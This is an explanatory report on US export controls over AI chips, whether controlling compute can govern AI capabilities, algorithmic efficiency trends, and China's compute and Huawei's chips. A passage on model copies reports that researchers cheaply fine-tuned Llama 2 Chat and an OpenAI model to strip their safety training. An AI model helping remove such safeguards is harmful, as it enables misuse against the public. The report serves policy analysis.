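# Tying access to AI chips to responsible use

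## What does it mean to tie access to AI chips to responsible use?

AI chips are data-centre processors that do the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Companies need very large numbers of them to build and run advanced models, meaning AI systems at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A small group of firms and governments decides who gets the chips. Tying access to responsible use means that a buyer gets chips, or a renter gets time on them, only after accepting limits on what it will do with them. The US government attaches such limits to some chip exports, and chipmakers and cloud companies have imposed a few of their own. What counts as "responsible" varies a good deal between cases.

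### What the chips do

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. The developer feeds in text, images or other data, the model produces a prediction, and a program adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This process repeats an enormous number of times. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and GPUs suit it because they can process many pieces of data at once, as Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* explains.

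After training, the chips are used to run the model, which engineers call inference. The weights now stay fixed, and the chips combine them with the user's text to compute a reply. One reply takes very little computing power, or "compute", compared with a training run, but a popular service has to produce replies for millions of people.

A rough calculation shows that a hundred chips are too few to train an advanced AI model. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can in theory perform up to about 989 trillion operations a second. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* mentions a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations (1 followed by 26 zeros) for a single training run. Running constantly at peak speed, one H100 would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand would take just under four months. Real chips fall short of their peak, so developers use more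 of them or wait longer. According to the paper, training advanced models requires tens of thousands of chips.

Memory also affects how many chips a model needs. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA, so a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would need 25 chips just to store them. Running a model for the public can therefore take thousands of chips as well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes talks in which Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, sought clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe for inference.

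Developers usually put all these chips in one place because spreading them out slows communication between them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that such a cluster fills a large data centre and draws a great deal of power, which makes it hard to hide. This is part of the case for using chips to control AI capabilities.

### From designer to user, and who can refuse

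Nvidia designs its chips, and contract manufacturers, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make them. The manufacturer or a specialist packaging firm then joins the processor to its memory. Server makers build the packaged chips into machines, and a data-centre operator installs the machines and either uses them itself or rents them out. Customers who rent use the chips over a network without ever taking possession of them, which lawyers call remote access.

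Governments can step in as early as the factory. Since 19 November 2026, US rules have required a licence before a chip factory or packaging firm hands over certain advanced chips whose designer lacks approved or authorised status (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rules reach factories in Taiwan because US export law covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The US government can also withhold a licence at the export stage, and the buyer's government can refuse the import. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Beijing was withholding approval for large imports of the H200, a successor to the H100, and that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong.

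When demand exceeds supply, the chipmaker has a say in who gets chips, because filling one order delays another. At the start of 2026, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for the year, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to Malay Mail's *Sources* (2026). Chips were still scarce in November, when new orders of the more powerful B300 faced waits of 26 to 40 weeks, according to Taiwanese press reports relayed in eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*.

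Nvidia has reportedly used this position to set its own terms. The Financial Times reported that the company had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms. The evidence is thin, since the instruction was oral, and The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia more than halved its list of authorised Asian buyers and that South-East Asian providers must now accept tracking software to become official partners.

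A cloud company can cut off a customer. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense after the Guardian and two partner outlets reported on a ministry system for storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the company does not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The episode also shows that a cloud company may see little of what its customers do with its services. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that Microsoft's outside investigators examined only the company's own business records, not the customer's data, and that Microsoft cited customer privacy as the reason.

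Public computing programmes also choose who gets access. A government that pays for compute can give it to people who could not otherwise afford it. Heim and colleagues suggest supporting academics, start-ups and poorer countries, or particular kinds of work, such as defences against AI misuse. Like a research funder, such a programme can set conditions. Being refused would matter a great deal to a university group but hardly at all to a company that can afford its own chips.

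### How an export licence works

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and grants licences under the procedure in *Part 750* of its export regulations.

The exporter normally applies, so the government learns about the buyer largely from the seller. BIS examines the item, its intended use and the reliability of each party, along with any available intelligence. It can also order a check on the recipient before deciding. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review the application and have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If they disagree, the case can go through a series of committees and as far as the President. The whole process is limited to 90 days, but time spent checking the recipient or negotiating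 conditions may not count toward the limit.

Officials review each licence application under a policy that the rules set for that class of item and destination. The policy may be a "presumption of denial" (the answer is no unless the applicant can show good reason) or a case-by-case review. Some exports need no application because they meet the terms of a standing licence exception.

A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, up to a stated quantity and value, and usually lasts four years. It can carry conditions, which the exporter must pass on in writing to whoever has to obey them. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue. BIS can revoke a licence without notice and order a shipment already under way to turn back, but revocation does not switch off chips already running in the buyer's data centre.

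Some restrictions depend on who will receive an item, and others on what it will be used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* treats the two separately. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, a register of people and organisations that the US government believes threaten its security or foreign policy interests. Sending them even fairly ordinary goods can require a licence. End-use controls apply regardless of the recipient. For example, an exporter needs a licence for any item covered by the regulations if it knows that the item will help to make chemical or biological weapons. A pump that could be exported to a dairy without a licence could therefore need one if it were going to a nerve-agent plant.

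In practice the categories overlap. The November 2026 rule includes what BIS calls an end-use control on data centres, but the "use" it covers is serving a particular kind of user. It applies when a data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the control can also take effect after chips are delivered, if the operator starts using them to serve such customers.

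### Measuring a chip

Rules about chips need a way of saying how powerful a chip is. The US measure is total processing performance, or TPP, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of their scores.

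NVIDIA lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains that the figure halves without it. The export rule counts only the speed without sparsity, which is about 989 trillion. That already includes the factor of 2, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The score is the same at 8 bits, because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long.

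The strictest category of control for data-centre chips starts at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of the H100's score. Chips with at least 1,600 TPP also fall into it if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. TPP can also describe a whole data centre. The November 2026 threshold for serving Chinese companies is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

TPP doesn't measure memory, so it misses the difference between the H100 and the H200. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* observes that the H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory. The two chips have the same processing performance, but the H200 moves data in and out of memory about 40 per cent faster.

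### Four kinds of condition

Since January 2026, US policy has allowed sales of H200s to Chinese companies case by case. Such a sale involves four kinds of condition, three of which appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The first concerns who the buyer is. A military end user or a company on the Entity List cannot qualify, however well it would behave after the sale.

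A buyer that plans to rent the chips out must also have procedures for checking its customers, so that barred parties cannot use them remotely. The exporter collects a description of these procedures and submits it to BIS, but the condition is effective only if the buyer follows them as promised.

A third kind of condition depends on the chip's performance. The H200 qualifies because its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a separate ceiling. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm these specifications before each shipment leaves, and may do so by testing a sample. The limits hold whatever the buyer intends, but they do not determine what the buyer uses the chip for, and a buyer can partly make up for slower chips by getting more of them.

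Finally, access can depend on what the buyer gives in return. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes legal measures that together amount to a 25 per cent fee on H200 exports to China. Whoever bears the cost, a fee does not limit what happens to the chips afterwards.

Some terms in the January rule do not depend on the buyer's conduct. One caps exports to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States, which limits how much computing power China gains.

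### What "responsible use" can mean

A promise about conduct can mean several things. The most basic is a promise not to divert the chips, which means keeping them with the people and in the places that the licence allows. Another is a promise not to put them to military use, which in the January rule extends to military intelligence and to nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. A company can keep one of these promises and break the other. For example, an approved buyer could keep all its chips in its own building but use them to design missiles.

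Secure storage of model weights is a separate issue, because a thief can take much of what the chips produced without taking the chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. The January rule sets no standard for storing weights, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires every exporter to describe the physical security at the buyer's site. If the buyer rents out its chips, BIS also forbids the transfer of weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission. Holland & Knight report that BIS ended a separate US export control on the weights of advanced models in November 2026, when it rescinded the rule that had created the control.

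The most demanding meaning of responsible use is safe development and deployment, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding against misuse, and holding back a release if the tests go badly. Most rules in force concern diversion, military use and, to a lesser degree, the handling of model weights. The January rule requires nine certifications from an exporter, but none covers the safety of the models the buyer will build.

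## Can controlling chips stand in for controlling AI capabilities?

The fullest case for treating chips as a lever on AI comes from Sastry and colleagues. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Building and running the most capable models takes a very large amount of compute.
2. Governments can detect large stocks of AI chips, keep them from particular users and count them, and only a handful of companies can make them.
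3. Data, algorithms, skilled people and finished models are harder to track or withhold.
4. Whoever decides where the chips go therefore influences who builds advanced models.

How far that conclusion holds depends on what influence over AI means. It could mean deciding who is first to build an advanced model, who can serve one to millions of people, or who can get a copy. The argument is good support for the claim that controlling chips gives the first kind of influence, partial support for the second, and hardly any for the third.

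### Why capability takes compute

The opening premise rests on scaling laws. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and their average error falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and weights. Developers have responded by spending more on compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Computation per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has lately grown about fivefold a year.

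The curve predicts a model's error at guessing words, but it does not reliably predict when a model will be able to solve a particular kind of problem. Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Compute alone also doesn't guarantee a good model, because a buyer with plenty of chips still needs skilled engineers. Allocating chips is therefore a better way to keep developers from building strong models than to choose which developers will succeed.

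### Four properties of chips

Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. An owner could still put them underground or inside another industrial plant. Most large data centres also do ordinary computing, so a satellite picture of a big building is little evidence on its own that the building is used for AI.

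The holder of a chip can shut a user out by cutting the connection, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once. But anyone can copy a published algorithm without depriving anyone else of it. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. AI companies now publish less about their methods, but a thief can still copy what they keep secret.

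Chips come in countable units with known specifications, so a measure such as TPP is possible. They also come from very few suppliers. When the paper appeared in 2024, Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, and one company, ASML, made all the machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so they can be controlled without affecting ordinary electronics.

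The paper rates compute against the other ingredients of AI, and against the finished product:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

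These are the authors' own judgements. The column for trained models explains much of what follows. Few companies can make an advanced model, but a copy is a computer file, which is hard to detect.

Compute may not remain a good point of control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period in which chip manufacturing is concentrated enough to support hardware controls is getting shorter. Restrictions give affected countries a reason to build their own supply chains. Developers may also learn to split a training run among several smaller sites, or to link large numbers of gaming cards, which would be slower but would avoid a rule written for data-centre chips.

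### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips is the total arithmetic in the run divided by what one chip gets through in the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip keeps up in practice. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, on H100s working at 40 per cent of their 989 trillion operations a second:

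10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500 chips

At 30 per cent utilisation, which Sastry and colleagues assume in a similar estimate, the run would need about 43,300 chips. The 32,500 chips would draw about 41 megawatts. Renting them for the 90 days at $5.60 an hour each, the paper's estimate of the price in early 2024, would cost about $390 million. A customer renting that many chips is almost certainly a large company or a state.

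A developer who can wait longer needs fewer chips, and 10,000 H100s would finish the same run in just under ten months. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the arithmetic, the run shrinks to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and needs about 16,250 chips for 90 days. More developers can then do what the export rules were meant to prevent, even though the rules haven't changed.

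### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers disagree about how often such a halving happens. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates of efficiency gains. One estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times.

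Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher figure by another route. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests, and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three families made by Meta, because models in a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

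That number is unreliable, because the three families imply yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50 times.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the efficiency gains by training small language models with and without particular innovations. Most innovations saved little compute. The big exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times the LSTM's efficiency at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one. By extending the performance curves to 2023 training budgets, they estimated an average efficiency gain of about 2.1 times a year since 2012. Their largest model had 29 million weights, so this is a long extrapolation, and the result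 is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve.

The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how long a chip control stays useful. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need, again for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, to match what takes 32,500 today:

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 15,500 | 7,400 | 3,500 |
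| 2.7 times (the 8.4-month halving) | 12,100 | 4,500 | 1,700 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 5,400 | 900 | 150 |

A developer with 760 H100s, the US threshold for serving Chinese companies, could match today's 10²⁶ run in a little over two years if algorithms improve sixfold a year, or in about five years if they improve 2.1-fold a year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which seems a fair reading of the evidence. The true rate may now be higher, because the model data behind the three figures in the table end in 2025 or earlier, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI could speed up algorithmic research by automating it. The same paper concludes that inspectors who want to catch every training run of a given capability must monitor more and more compute over time, or monitor broadly from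 the start.

### Compute as a measure of danger

Some laws place extra duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Like chip controls, these thresholds depend on a link between compute and capability, though they do not restrict access to chips.

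In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is that small models have improved very quickly. In about two years, the best scores on a public leaderboard by models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from about 39 to 77 per cent. Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. She adds that a FLOP count does not reflect safety training, so two models can have the same total even if one refuses dangerous requests and the other does not. She also notes that lawmakers had not explained why they set thresholds at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, or what a developer should count when a system combines several models.

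The leaderboard results are weaker evidence than they look against compute as a measure of capability. Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of weights, so a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. The small models were also newer than the large ones they beat, so the comparison partly reflects the algorithmic progress described above. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that, at any one time, the leading language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute.

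Hooker's objection to fixed numbers is harder to answer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A threshold meant to cover a few exceptional models would then cover dozens. Hooker proposes adjusting the threshold each year to cover a set percentile of new models, and using it together with an index of several risk measures. But a model that could do serious harm last year could fall below the new threshold without becoming any safer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds more modestly, as one tool among many, supplemented by capability tests.

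The difficulty of counting FLOP matters less for chip exports because officials count chips instead. The loose link between compute and danger still matters, though how much depends on what the controls are meant to achieve.

### Who can build an advanced model first

More efficient algorithms help every developer, including those with the most chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. A company with 100,000 chips can use the same new algorithm as one with 1,000, so it reaches new abilities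 first and has usually advanced further by the time the smaller company reaches them.

Figures from Ho and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how far a developer would fall behind if its compute were frozen. The best models improved by about 0.55 units of capability a year, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A developer with fixed compute would have improved by about 0.3 units a year through better algorithms alone. Each year, it would have fallen behind by 0.25 units, or five to six months of progress at the leading edge. This estimate is also very uncertain. The yearly loss could be nearly ten months using the researchers' low estimate of algorithmic progress, or only one month using their high estimate.

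This calculation assumes that every developer learns about improvements at the same time, but the leading companies keep some of them secret, which widens the gap. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important innovations help mainly at large scale, small developers also gain less from the ones they do hear about. Such innovations may show little benefit in small experiments, so a shortage of chips could slow research as well as training.

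The advantage of having more chips shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and more compute adds almost nothing to that. It is unclear which dangerous abilities have such a ceiling. An attacker who wants help making a pathogen needs a model that is good enough for the task, whether or not a better one exists elsewhere.

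*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) makes a similar distinction between relative and absolute capability. Chip controls can keep a rival behind for as long as extra compute adds capability, but if the aim is to stop anyone from having a certain capability, they can only delay its spread. The delay is valuable if defenders can use it, but sometimes they can't. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model.

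The argument is therefore sound on the narrow question of who builds a general-purpose advanced model first, though Sastry and colleagues themselves call allocating compute a blunt tool.

### Who can serve it to many users

Most of the compute that AI uses goes to running models for the public. Sastry and colleagues cite Google, where running models took 60 per cent of the energy used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud business, which said it made up 90 per cent of its workload. A company that cannot get the thousands of chips a popular service needs will struggle to offer one, even if it has an excellent model.

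Developers have also found ways to use compute after training to improve a model's answers. A model can reason at length in writing before it replies, or produce many answers and have a program select the best. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, at a much higher cost per answer. Hooker cites gains of 5 to 20 times from a wider set of such techniques.

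This is a serious gap in a law that counts only training FLOP. It matters less for chip controls, because the extra reasoning also has to run on chips. A company with a small supply of chips must choose between long reasoning for a few customers and quick replies for many.

The falling cost of running AI models weakens chip controls over time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Across a range of tests, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. Some of that drop may come from thinner profit margins, but a stock of chips too small to run a popular service today could well be enough to run it in two years.

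A model can also reach many people without a central service. Once its weights are public, thousands of users can each run a compressed version on their own computers with programs such as Ollama, so there is no central operator whose chip supply a government could cut off. Control over chips therefore limits large services built on the newest models, but it becomes less effective at limiting older models every year.

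### Who can obtain a copy

Someone who has a copy of a model needs only enough hardware to run it, and compression reduces that amount. A model compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4 usually loses some accuracy, but a trillion-weight model then fits on seven H100s rather than 25. A 30-billion-weight model at 4 bits takes up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model developed under US chip restrictions. According to Gomes, the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. A developer cannot take the weights back once they are published. Thieves can also obtain unpublished weights by hacking into a company or recruiting an insider. In all these cases, refusing to sell the recipient thousands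 of training chips comes too late, because the model has already been trained.

Sastry and colleagues accept this and argue that, because nobody can reliably find every copy of a dangerous model, governments need some control over development, before there is anything to copy. The argument is persuasive for models that don't yet exist, but early control doesn't help with models already in circulation, or with a new model whose developer has the chips and chooses to publish it.

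People who have a copy of a model's weights can also remove its safeguards cheaply. Researchers used $200 and one GPU to retrain Meta's Llama 2 Chat so that it complied with the great majority of harmful requests. Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem, because some companies let paying customers adjust a model through an online service. Gomes describes how researchers used OpenAI's service to undo a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

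Distillation transfers a model's abilities without its weights. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. The smaller model can then do well for its size with relatively little training, because the stronger model's developer has already done much of the work. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models when they estimated the sixfold yearly gain.

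Distillation needs a strong model to learn from, which someone with a great many chips must already have trained. This makes distillation more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. The company that owns the model can also look for suspicious accounts and block them. But chip controls do little to limit distillation, because a developer who copies a model needs far fewer chips than the one who first trained it.

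Most users of advanced models have neither a copy of the model nor any AI chips. They pay a company to run the model for them, and the company can limit or end their access at any time. Pilz and colleagues contrast this controlled, reversible access with publishing a model's weights. Providing access this way gives companies with many chips power over a great many users. But they exercise that power through their terms of service, and refusing to sell chips to a country does not by itself stop people there from subscribing. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud data centres with GPUs in just 30 countries, so in much of the world the only realistic choice is a foreign service or a downloaded model.

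### Small models with dangerous abilities

Some abilities have never required many chips. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model, predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, and training it took fewer than 10²³ FLOP, which 33 H100s could perform in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Sastry and colleagues are concerned that later biological models could help someone identify new pathogens with similarly modest resources. *Small models, big threats* (2026) raises a related problem with models under 30 billion weights, which increasingly run on cheap hardware and could support campaigns that harm society.

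The 2023 US executive order set a lower reporting threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker found this threshold both too broad and too easy to avoid. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but did not appear much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological material below half of the training data.

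A chip control strict enough to cover a cluster of 33 H100s would also restrict a large amount of harmless research. For biological threats, there are better places to intervene. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, since an attacker who has designed a pathogen on a computer still has to make it.

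## Have chip restrictions changed who has advanced models?

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, long enough to check the theory against results. The rules first covered chips at the level of Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. US officials tightened them in 2023, then added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, in late 2024, according to a guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Other rules keep China from buying the most advanced chip-making machines.

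Whether chip restrictions have succeeded depends on their aim. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI systems rather than chips as such, so success should be visible in the models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and saw the US advantage in owning far more chips to use across the economy. An advantage in chip ownership is an easier standard to meet, since a ban on selling chips will almost always leave the buyer with fewer. A harder test is whether the controls delay Chinese developers in getting advanced models or reduce the number of people they can offer them to.

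### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Nobody can observe how many chips China would have without the controls. US companies would probably still have more, because they spend more. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large US technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mainly in AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for China's major players. Some of that difference may result from the controls, since Chinese companies can't freely buy the chips they want.

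Other factors make the controls look weaker than they would be if everyone obeyed them and the rules never changed. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, stockpiled foreign parts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and their engineers have found ways to do more with less computing power.

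The rules kept changing. In 2025 the White House stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and then allowed them again. H200 sales became possible in January 2026, but Maggie Eastland reported that Nvidia had stopped making them by December. A small gap between Chinese and US models could therefore mean that chips matter less than expected, or that Chinese developers got them anyway.

### How much computing power China has

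Analysts add up different chips by converting them to "H100-equivalents", a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total in two ways. One analyst counted supply (shipments, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud access) and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague started from demand and estimated that serving Chinese users takes 237,000 running constantly, or 431,000 at a realistic 55 per cent utilisation. Adding a training cluster of about 128,000 brings the number in use to some 558,000. If only 20 per cent of the country's stock is in use at any moment, as the colleague assumed, the whole stock is 2.8 million.

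The close match is less reassuring than it looks, because the analyst's range for the last assumption is 10 to 30 per cent, which would put the total anywhere from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later estimated China's AI compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that about 1 million of the 2026 total is rented abroad. IFP also estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much compute for training as China.

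Individual data centres are easier to check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, published on 6 November 2026, gives the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, as 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site is one of the largest in China. It has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

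Researchers based the Horinger figure on the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Its size shows how much heat a building can shed, and so roughly how much electricity the computers inside can draw. This method gave a capacity of 286 megawatts for the four buildings with dense cooling, three of them in operation. The site's substation suggested 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the researchers then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing for the delay before installation, to estimate that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The substation and generator figures support the power estimate much better than the chip estimate, because satellite images don't show what is inside the servers. Still, the chip count would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

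The Huawei site at Horinger reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. According to figures from Epoch AI, the largest site in the world had about that many in August 2024, so Horinger is two years behind on this measure. Epoch AI also found that the record doubles every seven months. China is held back by a shortage of good chips, not of electricity. Horinger draws 170 megawatts and uses about 2.5 times as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2, but China has power to spare.

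The 7 per cent figure compares two sites, not two countries, and it leaves out the chips that Chinese developers use abroad. Horinger is still large enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 81,000 H100s could complete one in about 36 days, though Huawei's chips would probably take longer.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each is slower. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Adjusted for performance, the gap is much wider, at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s against 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which went on sale in 2022.

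The main bottleneck is memory. China's producers made little HBM at the start of 2026, so Huawei designed one version of the chip, the 950PR, to work with slower memory. Epoch expects that version to account for 750,000 of the 1.5 million. It expects another 430,000 to use old Samsung memory or memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 to use memory smuggled more recently. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The controls on memory and chip-making machines may therefore have limited China's own supply more than the ban on finished chips, which by itself gives buyers a reason to turn to Huawei.

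Ascend chips are more competitive for running models than for training them. To produce each new word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Nvidia chip delivers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar.

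Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely for the main training of large ones. Z.ai, however, says it trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by another company, Meituan, that it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic chips. Such cases are uncommon partly because of software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented.

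DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is the best-known model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechInsights (2026) presented it as achieving GPT-5-class performance on chips that "weren't supposed to work". But a model that runs on Huawei chips may have been trained on other chips.

### Which chips trained the leading Chinese models

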